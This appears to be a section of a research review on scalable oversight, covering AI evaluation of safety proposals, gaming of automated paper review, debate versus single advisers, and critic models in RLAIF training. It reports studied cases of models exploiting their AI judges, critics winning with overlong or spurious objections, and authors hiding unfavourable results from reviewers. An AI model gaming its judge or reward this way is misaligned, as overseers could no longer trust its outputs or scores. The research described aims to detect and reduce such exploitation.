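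*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. This required reliable human judgements, which were hard to get. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Agreement rose to 68 percent after researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements.

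The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. Other researchers agreed with the choice of preferred proposal in an estimated 77 percent of cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance. Even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain, because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about plus or minus 10 points.

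Some of the models' mistakes resemble those of AI reviewers that are swayed by polish. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt's question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points.

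Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experienced researchers, not which ideas would have worked. If developers used such preferences as a reward, a model could get a perfect score by predicting what researchers approve of. That would be useful where the researchers' judgement is good, but the model would also reproduce the mistakes they share.

### Review as a problem of reward design

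Scientific publishing rewards human authors for passing review, though not through reinforcement learning. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that automated review is therefore a high-stakes problem of reward design. An editor wants good science but can observe only signs of it, such as shared code or a plan registered in advance. Once papers get attention based on those signs, researchers have a reason to put more effort into them and less into things reviewers don't measure, such as better theory.

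Hullman distinguishes checks of integrity from judgements of scientific value. Software can usefully check whether references are real and whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, because a paper that fails has a basic problem. Passing these checks doesn't make a paper good. A result that holds across many datasets might reflect a model's real ability, or the same leaked test answers in every dataset. Hullman found 23 recent papers on AI review that linked detectable signs to research quality, and argues that this literature often blurs the distinction between integrity and value.

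One sign on Hullman's list is whether a reviewer can trace a paper's conclusions to specific evidence. The invented honesty paper would pass this check, because the rise from 60 to 72 percent in its abstract can be traced to the bottom row of its table. An author who knew that reviewers checked only this would have no reason to mention the flat row above it. Reviewers could also check whether any other result contradicts the claim, but authors could respond by deleting the flat row.

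Hullman concludes that all AI reviewers can be gamed, but that this isn't a reason to ban them. Hullman recommends that developers state what each sign is supposed to show, how it should affect a decision, and how authors are likely to respond. The argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much effort authors would redirect, but it suggests that a reviewer's score on a fixed set of old papers will overstate its performance once authors know how it works.

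### One adviser or two

An opponent might help because, unlike a fixed checklist, it can respond to each new trick. A critique model reads an answer and writes objections for the judge. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

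An adviser who wanted the honesty paper accepted could talk at length about the 12-point average gain. An opponent would need only one sentence to point out that the rate of honest answers to new questions stayed at 60 percent. The judge might never have found that figure alone, but could check it in seconds after hearing about it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, skilled human debaters helped human judges, but GPT-4 debaters did not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when judges in the 2023 experiment had a single human adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

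Two studies from 2024 used language models as debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see the text being debated were more accurate after a debate than with one adviser. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. They found smaller gains or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers, which made them less accurate.

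Two details limit how well these comparisons apply to reviewing papers. Some of the single advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would with an adviser free to choose. And when the judge can't see the text, debaters may help just by quoting it. A reviewer has the whole paper, so the weaker results are more relevant. But a reviewer who never looks at a table is in much the same position as a judge who can't see it.

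Later experiments with human judges were more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after they heard from a single adviser. Advisers tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise reports that debate corrected far more of people's beliefs than it reversed.

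For weaker AI judges, the same paper found effects ranging from significant improvement to decline. Panels of several AI judges didn't improve overall performance. When all the members of a panel were the same model, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones. So evidence that debate helps people is a poor guide to whether it will help an AI overseer.

Debaters' own beliefs also affect their arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them argue both for and against those views. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that contradicted the debater's beliefs higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance.

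Those questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate leads to the truth. It does support the idea that debaters are at a disadvantage when they argue against their own beliefs. That would help a judge if debaters usually believe the truth, but if both believe the same falsehood, the one assigned to the correct side will be at a disadvantage. When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker, who could answer an argument without facing a reply.

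### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why a critic helps some AI judges and not others in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its solution. Another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic, and the strong model defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

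The table shows how macro-F1 changed when the researchers added a critic. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts nearly everything scores badly. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
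|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. On a programming problem, a critic might supply an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking who was right.

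Judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed, so the critic had made them better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones. A second adviser who supported the solution gave no such benefit in the programming tests, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

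Elasky and colleagues also found that a single objection worked as well as a full debate, and that further rounds almost never changed the verdict. This suggests that an editor could skip the debate, have a critic write one objection, and require the judge to verify it before deciding.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the first Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. But a developer can easily test both conditions before using a critic, by measuring whether it detects errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its objections.

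A judge too weak to referee a debate may do better when its advisers try to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their differences step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this raised results for the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average but lowered them by 2.8 and 3.7 percent for two stronger ones. The weak judge presumably found an agreed answer easier to check than two sophisticated cases. The method could miss an error that both advisers share, because they would have no disagreement to resolve.

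### Training the critic as well

These experiments tested judges on answers from models that weren't learning from the verdicts. Judging is harder when the author trains against the judge, and the critic can train at the same time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tried this with competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

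A Gemini model learned to play both author and critic, while a smaller, fixed Gemini model served as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the author soon learned to exploit the judge. The author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was right. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the author's accuracy held up.

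| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, which closed 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that declines after it. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the author reply to the critic made up for this.

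The critic can exploit the judge too, because it earns its reward by getting the author's answer rejected, whether or not the answer is wrong. In early trials, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

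In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the author became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two teams used different models and problems, so it isn't clear why their results differed. In a journal, a critic like that would get sound papers rejected, so a developer also has to track false alarms during training.

Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a critic can often point to one faulty step that the judge can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate would work as well for an overall safety assessment. Even if a critic narrowed the dispute to how much one experiment shows about a future model, experts might still disagree. Existing methods also have no good way to combine many uncertain judgements that share assumptions. Debate could still help if the narrower question is easier to judge than the original,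 but researchers don't yet know how often that is true in safety research.
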